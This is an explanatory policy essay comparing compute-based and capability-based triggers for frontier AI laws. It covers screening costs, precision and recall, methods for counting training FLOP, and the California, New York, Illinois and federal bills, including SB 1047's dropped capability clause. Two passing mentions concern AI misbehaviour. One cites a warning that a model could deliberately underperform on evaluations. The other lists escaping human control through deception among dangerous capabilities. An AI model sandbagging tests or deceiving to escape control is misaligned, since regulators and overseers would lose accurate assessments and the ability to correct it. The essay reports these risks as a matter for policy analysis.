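# Compute Triggers and Capability Triggers for Frontier AI Rules: What Each Costs to Apply

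## Why deciding which models are covered has a cost of its own

Frontier AI rules are laws and policies that place extra duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Every such rule needs a trigger, the test that decides whether its obligations apply to a given model or developer. A model that meets the trigger is a covered model. Most proposals use one or both of two tests: a compute trigger, based on how much calculation went into training the model, and a capability trigger, based on what evaluations show the model can do.

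Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as help an amateur build a biological weapon, rather than how much compute was used to train it, and a capability trigger addresses that concern directly. But applying one is circular, because only dangerous models need an in-depth safety evaluation, and only an evaluation shows which models are dangerous. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that without some prior threshold, developers would have to run expensive evaluations on every new model. It says that thousands of those evaluations would be of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and that startups would be hit hardest.

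A legislature can write a law for "any model that gives real help with a biological weapon", but each developer then has to spend money and time finding out whether its own model is one of those. How serious this objection is depends on the price of one test and on how many models would need testing. The cost would also be uneven. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies tying safety measures to what their models can do. A capability trigger might add little cost for companies that test anyway. Most of the new cost would fall on developers who would otherwise not have tested.

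Developers could also skip the test and guess whether the rules cover their models, but they could guess wrong. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, an unclear scope leads some companies to comply with rules that do not bind them and others to break rules that do, and leaves the public with weaker protection and more litigation. Under one federal bill, a violation could cost a developer up to $1 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

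### What the two triggers measure

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but there is no agreed definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the term as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best on a wide range of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The category therefore changes whenever the best model improves. This definition also brings back a mild form of the circularity, because nobody can tell how far a model is behind the best without first running the benchmarks on it.

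Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. Existing laws set compute triggers at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and usually do, because they have to budget for the run.

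A capability evaluation checks whether a model can do things the evaluators specified in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such assessments as a basis for later decisions, such as those about safeguards. They range from cheap benchmarks to expensive full evaluations. A full evaluation is an in-depth test of dangerous capabilities in which experts probe the model, the model attempts long tasks as an agent, or human volunteers try something difficult with and without its help.

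Evaluators have to test a frontier model because its capabilities emerge in training and cannot be read from its design. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), developers do not know what a system will be capable of until they test it, and sometimes testing fails to tell them. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance through prompting, tools or further training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that small changes in a prompt can produce large differences in a model's output, and that it is especially hard to prove that a capability is absent. A model that passes as harmless may be harmless, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit its capabilities, and more thorough elicitation costs more.

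### Screening cost and oversight workload

A developer's duties once its model is covered vary from law to law, but several are common. The lightest is to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company looks for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. Incident reporting is more demanding. In Illinois, for example, large developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). A third duty is to pay an independent firm to audit the developer's compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond what California and New York require.

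The heaviest duty is review before release, because the developer has a finished product it cannot yet sell. Something close to this has happened in the United States. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and launched it broadly after the administration approved.

All of this is oversight workload, the work that regulators and developers do on models once they are covered. Screening cost is the money, staff and time spent deciding whether a model is covered. People often conflate the two when they call a rule burdensome, and the same activity can count as either. A full evaluation is a screening cost if it decides whether the law applies, but part of the oversight workload if the law already applies and requires it.

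Deciding which models a rule covers can be cheap even when overseeing those models is expensive, or the reverse. Counting FLOP costs very little per model, however many models there are. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If the legal threshold stayed at 10^26 FLOP, screening would remain almost free, but the oversight workload would grow about sevenfold between 2027 and 2030.

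Either cost can land on the developer, the regulator or an outside evaluator, and for screening the choice affects how far anyone can trust the answer:

- The developer knows its model best and can test it most cheaply. It also gains from a result that leaves it outside the law. Heim and Koessler warned that companies could choose convenient evaluations, or have a model deliberately underperform. And when a company alone decides whether a rule binds it, the rule may bind hardly anyone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier AI policy in New York as a case where that arrangement can produce widespread "null compliance".
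- If the regulator runs the tests, taxpayers pay, and the agency needs skilled staff and access to models from companies that may turn out to owe it nothing.
- An outside evaluator can be more independent than the developer and more expert than the agency. Somebody still has to pay its fees, and somebody has to check that it is competent.

Legislators face the same choice when they decide who tests models that are already covered. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. One would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two rely on independent verification organizations.

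Screening also takes time, and a developer that learns only after training that it is covered cannot go back and change how it handled its training data. The California report concludes that some duties are hard to impose unless developers can tell early whether they are covered. A provision reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires officials who recommend changes to the state's definitions to take this into account.

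### Precision and recall

A trigger can wrongly cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones, and two standard measures track these errors separately. Precision is the share of covered models that have the capability the law is meant to address. Recall is the share of models with that capability that the trigger covers.

Suppose three out of ten models are dangerous, meaning that they have the capability in question. The trigger covers four models, two of which are dangerous.

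| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Not caught | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and recall is 2 out of 3, or about 67%. The developers of the two harmless models in the top row write frameworks and pay auditors, and the regulator reads the results, but none of this work makes anyone safer. The rule misses the one dangerous model in the second row, so that model adds no work but also gets no oversight.

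Lawmakers can usually improve either precision or recall by giving up some of the other. A trigger that caught all ten models would have perfect recall, but its precision would drop to 30%. How much precision to give up depends on the duty. Requiring two harmless developers to publish a document wastes little, but holding back two harmless products for months while officials review them wastes a lot. For a duty like that review, a lawmaker might reasonably accept a stricter trigger and a greater risk of missing a model that should be covered.

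Precision is also easier to check than recall. To measure this trigger's precision, evaluators need to test only the four models it caught, and the law may require those tests anyway. To measure its recall, they would also have to test the other six, and a cheap trigger is meant to avoid that expense. A regulator could therefore have good data on how often the trigger catches models that aren't dangerous, but almost none on how many dangerous models it misses.

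### The chain of proxies

A trigger makes such errors because lawmakers care about risk, the likelihood and severity of harm, but the trigger measures only a stand-in for it. Capability stands in for risk, and compute stands in for capability. Heim and Koessler added a step between compute and capability, because compute most directly predicts a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions. In their account, compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

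Errors accumulate along such a chain, so the overall correlation can be noticeably weaker than any single link. Suppose that each of the three correlations were 0.9 (an invented number), that every relationship were linear, and that each quantity affected the later ones only through the next link. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

A model's capabilities can improve abruptly as its loss falls. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a benchmark of addition, subtraction and multiplication before performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides smoother progress. They may be right, but this gives regulators limited reassurance, because for many dangerous tasks what matters is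 whether the model succeeds.

Capability is only loosely tied to risk because, as Koessler and colleagues stressed, risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many malicious actors want to use it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Two models with the same skill at finding software flaws can pose quite different risks if one is open to everybody and the other only to a few vetted security teams. So even a trigger that measured capability perfectly would catch some models that never do any harm. It would still track risk more closely than a compute trigger, which has the same problem and is also only loosely tied to capability.

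Koessler and colleagues argued that, in theory, a trigger would ideally be based on risk itself rather than on a proxy such as compute or capability, but they judged risk estimates too unreliable to base decisions on. The closer a measure is to risk, the more relevant it is and the harder it is to take, so the practical debate is between compute and capability.

Supporters of a compute trigger would cover every model above a set number of FLOP and accept some errors, because developers can count compute cheaply and know before training whether a model will be covered. Maldonado and others who favor a capability trigger would define coverage by the abilities that make a model dangerous, because a fixed FLOP threshold will increasingly cover harmless models and miss risky ones. Others want a staged trigger, in which a cheap test selects the models that get a more expensive one. *Draft Report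 of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) recommends compute as the first filter and capability evaluations to make up for the limits of compute.

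## The case for compute triggers

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI argue for compute triggers in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that no other measure is as good at picking out a few models from many before anyone has tested them. Lawmakers use similar proxies in other fields. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform of that size may be harmless.

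### The claims for compute

The rest of the argument depends on compute tracking capability. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which researchers have measured across many training runs. As developers use more compute, loss falls along a fairly predictable curve. Lower loss usually brings better performance on practical tasks. Exceptions include tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, though performance on some of these recovered as models grew further. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that scaling laws describe past training runs and may not hold in future. They would weaken, for example, if pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from a broad body of data, became less important.

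Pre-training has become less important since mid-2024. Developers now put much more compute into post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Estimates from 2024 already suggested that post-training methods could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. That is a large gain, given that the two main legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, are only a factor of ten apart.

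Heim and Koessler replied that such gains are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Some of the methods also work better on larger models, so models with more compute should stay ahead. This may well be right about how models rank against each other, but a law sets a fixed compute threshold, and models below it will become more capable if post-training keeps improving. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators leave a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude, which would bring more harmless models under the law.

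The claim about timing is stronger. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a law with a compute trigger can require precautions during training, such as security good enough to prevent theft of the model. A capability trigger comes too late for that unless developers forecast capabilities, and forecasters disagree so much that Heim and Koessler considered such forecasts highly unreliable.

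Outsiders can also check compute more easily than capability. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, and can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data. To check a claim about capability, an outsider needs access to the model and may have to repeat the tests. The cloud check is less reliable when a developer owns its data centers, because the regulated company then holds the usage records. Without access to records, outsiders can only estimate. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, with an officially reported figure above 10^25 FLOP. They had to rely on estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

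With a given design and training algorithm, a developer that reduces compute to stay below the threshold also gets a less capable model. Under a benchmark trigger, by contrast, a developer might lower its model's score and keep nearly all of the capability. However, algorithms keep improving, which reduces the compute that a given capability requires. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress rather than evasion. They are right about the motive, but a dangerous model below the threshold is a problem regardless.

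Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares startups and academics without a separate test of company size. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and of 10^26 at about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final run and assuming cheap rental. The threshold protects smaller developers less as chips improve. Operations per dollar on machine-learning chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years, and at that rate a $70 million run would cost about $35 million two years later and under $20 million after four.

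Other measures work less well as triggers. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, is easy to count, but developers can change it a great deal without much effect on what the model can do. "Effective compute" adjusts FLOP for improvements in algorithms, which would address the main weakness of a fixed FLOP threshold. But calculating it requires choosing a measure of performance and may require details of algorithms that developers keep secret. Heim and Koessler think it could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but they recommended against using it in regulation for now.

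### How to count training compute

In mid-2024 there was no standard method for counting training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) now set out two methods and let developers use others. The guidelines, which are not binding, explain how the Commission will apply the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk.

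One method works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making a prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the sum is:

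6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of 10^26. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are used for any one token, so putting the full number of parameters into the formula would overstate their compute.

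The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilization, the share of that peak the chips actually achieve. Suppose that a developer trained the same model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 70 days at 40% utilization (invented figures, but plausible ones). The European Commission takes the peak speed of an H100 as 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and 70 days is 6,048,000 seconds, so:

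16,000 × 6,048,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Utilization is the least certain of the four inputs. A developer that assumed 50% here would get 4.8 × 10^25.

The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, if it documents its assumptions. An error of that size matters only near the threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold, while one that reports 5 × 10^24 is safely below it. Heim and Koessler thought the exact estimation method was not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute grows by 30% in about ten weeks.

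### What makes the count less simple

Both calculations are easiest for a single large run on existing data. Training now has more parts, and someone has to decide which ones count toward the compute total.

Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone. They noted that researchers had established scaling laws only for pre-training compute, and that developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to keep recounting. They also thought leaving out fine-tuning made little difference, because it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. The growth of reinforcement learning has weakened this last argument. If a model used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, another 14% would bring it to 9.1 × 10^25, still below the 10^26 threshold. But if reinforcement learning used half as much compute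 as pre-training, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, and the law would cover the model only if post-training counted.

The European Commission does count it. Its general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

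Counting post-training makes the total harder to know in advance, since a developer may decide late how much reinforcement learning to do. The Commission tells developers to estimate the total before pre-training begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate reaches the threshold, and otherwise keep tracking their compute throughout the model's life. The Commission treats everything a developer later builds on the same pre-training run as one model, so the compute used for updates counts toward the same total.

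The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model) toward the total, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Generation can account for most of the total. Suppose the samples are equally long and the model being trained generated them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Generating the 100 samples then takes 200 units of compute, and training on the best 10 takes 60. The 6 × P × D formula would count only the 60, or 23% of the total.

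Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because a model may make many attempts for each one it learns from. The Commission's general rule implies that the failed attempts also count. A developer would probably find it easier to count chip-hours for this kind of training.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". When counting the student's training compute, the European Commission leaves out the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens for a 30-billion-parameter student, and the developer keeps this data private. Generating the data takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and training the student takes about 1.8 × 10^23, for a total of roughly 10^24. That total is about a fortieth of the parent's own training compute and a tenth of the EU threshold, even if the student learns much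 of what made the parent worth regulating.

Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a clause in an earlier version of the state's law that also covered smaller models with capabilities similar to a frontier model's, if their compute cost more than $5 million. The legislature's rewrite of the law omits the clause.

The remaining difficulty is modification by another company. The European Commission holds that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could use 10^25 FLOP to modify it and stay below the threshold of about 1.3 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. A company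 that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify this model would therefore be covered if it could not determine the original figure, and exempt if it could. The Commission says that few modifications may reach the threshold at present, and that it wrote the rule mainly for the future.

Even with these complications, developers can count compute using only records they already keep or could easily keep. But the result now depends on counting conventions, which regulators have to write down and keep up to date. The New York and Illinois laws include post-training in the count but do not specify a method or a margin of error.

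### Compute triggers in American law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained both a compute test and a capability test. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" largely by capability. The model had to be broad, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

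A developer could not have applied that definition without evaluating its model. For its reporting duties, the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions and used compute thresholds until then. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No developer had officially reported a model above the higher threshold by July 2024, so the order was aimed at future models. Heim and Koessler were unsure about the lower threshold because specialized biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, which would bring many more developers under the rule, and because researchers know less about how such tools scale.

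Three states have since adopted the 10^26 figure without the capability definition. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that in March 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act that closely tracks California's law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that Illinois followed in July.

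California, New York and Illinois define the models they cover in almost identical terms. The California Department of Technology reproduces the state's threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The same rule appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois texts also include dangerous capabilities in their definition of catastrophic risk, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. This definition affects what developers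 have to assess and report, but not which models are covered.

Revenue decides who owes the heavier duties. All three states reserve them for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. (California's earlier SB 1047 had instead combined the 10^26 figure with a training cost above $100 million, as a California Assembly analysis shows.)

A federal proposal goes further in using revenue. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million line, but excludes developers with $50 million or less in revenue from its definition of a frontier developer. A well-funded laboratory with a 10^26 model and little revenue would owe some duties in Illinois but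 fall outside the federal definition. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| Text | Compute trigger | Revenue for basic duties | Revenue for heavier duties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | No minimum | Over $500 million | No |
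| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | No minimum | Over $500 million | No |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | No minimum | Over $500 million | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10^26 | Over $50 million | Over $500 million | Yes |

The basic duties are light. In Illinois, a frontier developer below the $500 million threshold has to publish a short report with each new model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. None of these items requires testing. The developer also has to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York sets the same limit, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours in cases involving death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review.

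Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, they share the cost of running the program, so taxpayers do not pay for oversight. But none of the three state laws sets a maximum level of risk or requires official approval before release. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework. Under the federal draft, auditors would also judge whether the framework is good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

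Penalties are small for companies of this size. The New York State Senate text and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The New York and Illinois penalties for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face no fine for breaching their basic duties.

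All of this fits the principle in *Training Compute Thresholds* that cruder measures should carry requirements that are cheaper to meet and less final. If a harmless model crosses 10^26 FLOP, a small developer publishes one more web page and a large one adds the model to a framework it already has. Because such mistakes create little extra work, the crude trigger is hard to object to, but the state laws are also weak evidence that compute alone could support a duty like review before release.

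California's law also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the largest models grow, this standard points toward a higher compute threshold, so a model covered one year could drop out the next without having become any less capable. The legislature recognized part of this problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which accept that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

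## The case for capability triggers

California's legislators left dangerous models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier to a later law. A capability trigger would cover these models from the start. Its supporters argue that developers should have the same duties for any two models that can do the same harm, however much compute went into each. A compute trigger treats the models differently when one developer reaches the same capability with less compute, which developers are always trying to do.

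### Compute is a cost

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made the economic side of this argument in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in April 2024. Ball compared compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. A bank can stay below a capital threshold only by staying small, and companies generally want to grow. Compute, however, is an expense. Developers already save money if they can build the same model with less of it, and a compute trigger gives them another reason to do so.

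Heim and Koessler pointed out that a developer cannot cut compute without losing capability, as long as its methods stay the same. Ball argues that methods soon change. Startups and academics have to economize on compute, as do Chinese companies short of chips because of US export controls. The largest companies economize too, because even a tiny gain in efficiency can save them millions of dollars.

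Ball's examples vary in strength. Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, had released a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters. But by the 6 × P × D formula, such a model uses just as much training compute if it trains on 18 times as many tokens. A method from the Japanese company Sakana AI is a bigger problem for a compute trigger. Its researchers merged existing open models into a new one that scored higher on benchmarks than either original, and they needed very little compute because they trained nothing from scratch. Ball noted that nobody yet knew how well merging would work elsewhere.

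As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. Ball thought this left lawmakers with two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold to match the frontier, the law would cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities with less compute. If they left it at 10^26 FLOP, the law would eventually cover much of the industry. A fixed threshold can lose precision and recall at the same time, because one developer can use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a harmless model while another trains a dangerous one with less.

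American export controls on supercomputers had a similar problem in the 1990s and early 2000s. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts, officials defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the metric became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

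### What a count of training compute leaves out

A model's abilities also depend on inference compute, the calculation it performs when somebody uses it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to get more out of a finished model, such as having it reason step by step, or having it produce many answers and keeping the best. None of them adds to training compute. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 10% of attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that the user can tell when one succeeds. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is then:

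1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

One model's success rate has risen from 10% to nearly 90% with no change in its training compute. A capability evaluation can measure the higher rate if the evaluators allow 20 attempts.

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a later Hyperdimensional piece by Ball, adds that training compute can be hard to verify. Developers were learning to spread one training run over several places. A cloud company can confirm a customer's total compute only if it supplied all of it, so outsiders would find it harder to check a run spread over several providers.

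Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) appeared a few months after Ball's first article. Hooker, who headed the research lab Cohere For AI, concluded that compute thresholds as governments had implemented them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers were overestimating how well anyone could predict which abilities would emerge at which scale. She also observed that no model then in use met the criteria in President Biden's executive order, so the order addressed imagined future risks while models already in use went unaudited. That last point is now mainly of historical interest, given how many models Epoch AI expects above 10^26 FLOP by 2027.

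Hooker's point about prediction is harder to dismiss, but it also counts against capability triggers. If nobody can predict which abilities a training run will produce, a compute threshold is a poor guide to danger, but developers also cannot know in advance whether a capability trigger will cover their models.

### Too many harmless models, too few dangerous ones

Hooker's essay influenced the companies' thinking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites it for the claim that a compute threshold may exclude small models with harmful capabilities and "inundate evaluators" with large ones that have only benign capabilities. Epoch AI projects over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If 10 out of 200 such models had a dangerous capability (an invented number) and the law required a full evaluation of all 200, evaluators would spend 95% of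 their effort on harmless models. Because evaluators are scarce, this could delay evaluations of the dangerous ones.

The Forum preferred capability thresholds, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. It called them an effective compromise between compute, which is further from harm, and risk, which is harder to estimate, and reported that they were the most common type in companies' safety frameworks. It conceded that they can fail to reflect how people will use a system. One newer approach tries to correct for this by starting from outcomes society cannot accept. The developer writes scenarios in which somebody uses a model to bring about such an outcome, then tests whether the model could uniquely make one of those scenarios possible.

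However, the Forum was writing about thresholds that companies set for themselves. A company can use its own test results to choose safeguards without anyone else having to agree with its interpretation. A legislature that adopted the same threshold would have to define it precisely enough for a court to apply. It would also face the circularity problem unless it put a cheaper test first. The Forum saw a use for compute as an initial filter.

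Ball did not propose a capability trigger either. He advised dropping compute thresholds as triggers for regulation, amending existing law where AI exposed gaps, and developing voluntary testing standards. He would have allowed reporting requirements at the frontier, and later wrote that a threshold was fine for ensuring that the largest developers talked to the government. His objection is therefore weaker against the reporting duties in today's state laws than against costlier duties. Two attempts at a capability trigger, one in a bill and one in an executive order, better show how such a rule might work.

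### SB 1047's capability clause

California's SB 1047 began with both kinds of trigger. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or if it was trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform at least as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Performance was to be judged on the benchmarks commonly used to assess the general abilities of leading models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes both tests in full.

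To apply the second test, a developer would have had to do roughly the following:

1. Choose the benchmarks.
2. Estimate what a 10^26 FLOP model would have scored on them in 2024.
3. Work out how much compute it would take to reach that score with current methods.
4. Compare that figure with the compute planned for its own model.

The second step was awkward because the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less. Developers would have had to extrapolate the score of a model that did not exist, then compare their own models with that score.

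The clause still had advantages. It depended on the performance a developer could reasonably expect, so a developer could apply it before training. It relied on general benchmarks, so nobody needed a full evaluation to find out whether the law applied. In effect, it was a compute threshold that would fall automatically as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year (an invented rate), the threshold would fall from 10^26 FLOP in 2024 to 5 × 10^25 in 2025 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028.

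This automatic adjustment was also the clause's main weakness, because it tied coverage to general performance in 2024 rather than to any dangerous ability. If models at that level turned out to be harmless, the law would have kept covering them as they became cheaper and more numerous.

The wording was also vague. An earlier version, as summarized by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, referred only to "similar performance capabilities" on commonly used benchmarks, and the May text still did not specify how similar a model had to be. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers what would happen if Congress passed a clause like this without explicitly authorizing an agency to update the compute figure each year. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A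 developer could challenge the agency's figure, and a judge would decide how much compute was now needed to match a 2024 model.

### Why the clause was dropped, and what replaced it

Critics feared that the clause would catch more and more small developers. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, they worried that it would eventually cover smaller models of similar general capability, even ones that performed strictly worse on any given benchmark. In Transformer's *Wiener*, Wiener said "We're not looking to cover startups" and described the bill as aimed only at the "absolute largest models". Part of the criticism was about vague wording, which legislators could have fixed. The rest was about covering capable models regardless of size, which is what supporters of capability triggers want.

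In June 2024 Wiener removed the clause and added a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million. The definition now joined its conditions with "and" instead of "or". The table shows the effect on four invented models. It assumes that B, C and D are trained some years after A, when compute is cheaper, and that the compute threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute cost | Matches a 2024 model trained on 10^26 FLOP? | May 2024 text | Final text |
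|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | $210 million | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | $60 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| C | 3 × 10^25 | $6 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| D | 3 × 10^25 | $6 million | No | Not covered | Not covered |

The capability clause was meant to cover models like Model C. The cost floor removed that clause and also exempted Model B, which had met the original compute test.

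*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* judged that the $100 million floor would change nothing in the short term, since a 10^26 FLOP run already cost more than that. But at Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million for such a run, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the floor would have raised the effective threshold immediately. If operations per dollar kept doubling every 2.1 years, the same sum would buy about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP four years later, ignoring the bill's adjustment for inflation. At the invented rate above, the May text would by then have covered models from about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The thresholds in the two versions, nearly equal at first, would therefore have differed more than 80-fold after four years.

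From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold, but only a new statute could have changed the cost floor. If the agency had found a dangerous model that took $6 million to train, it could not have covered that model by lowering the compute threshold. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the switch to a cost floor the big change that severely weakened the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no developer had to apply either version.

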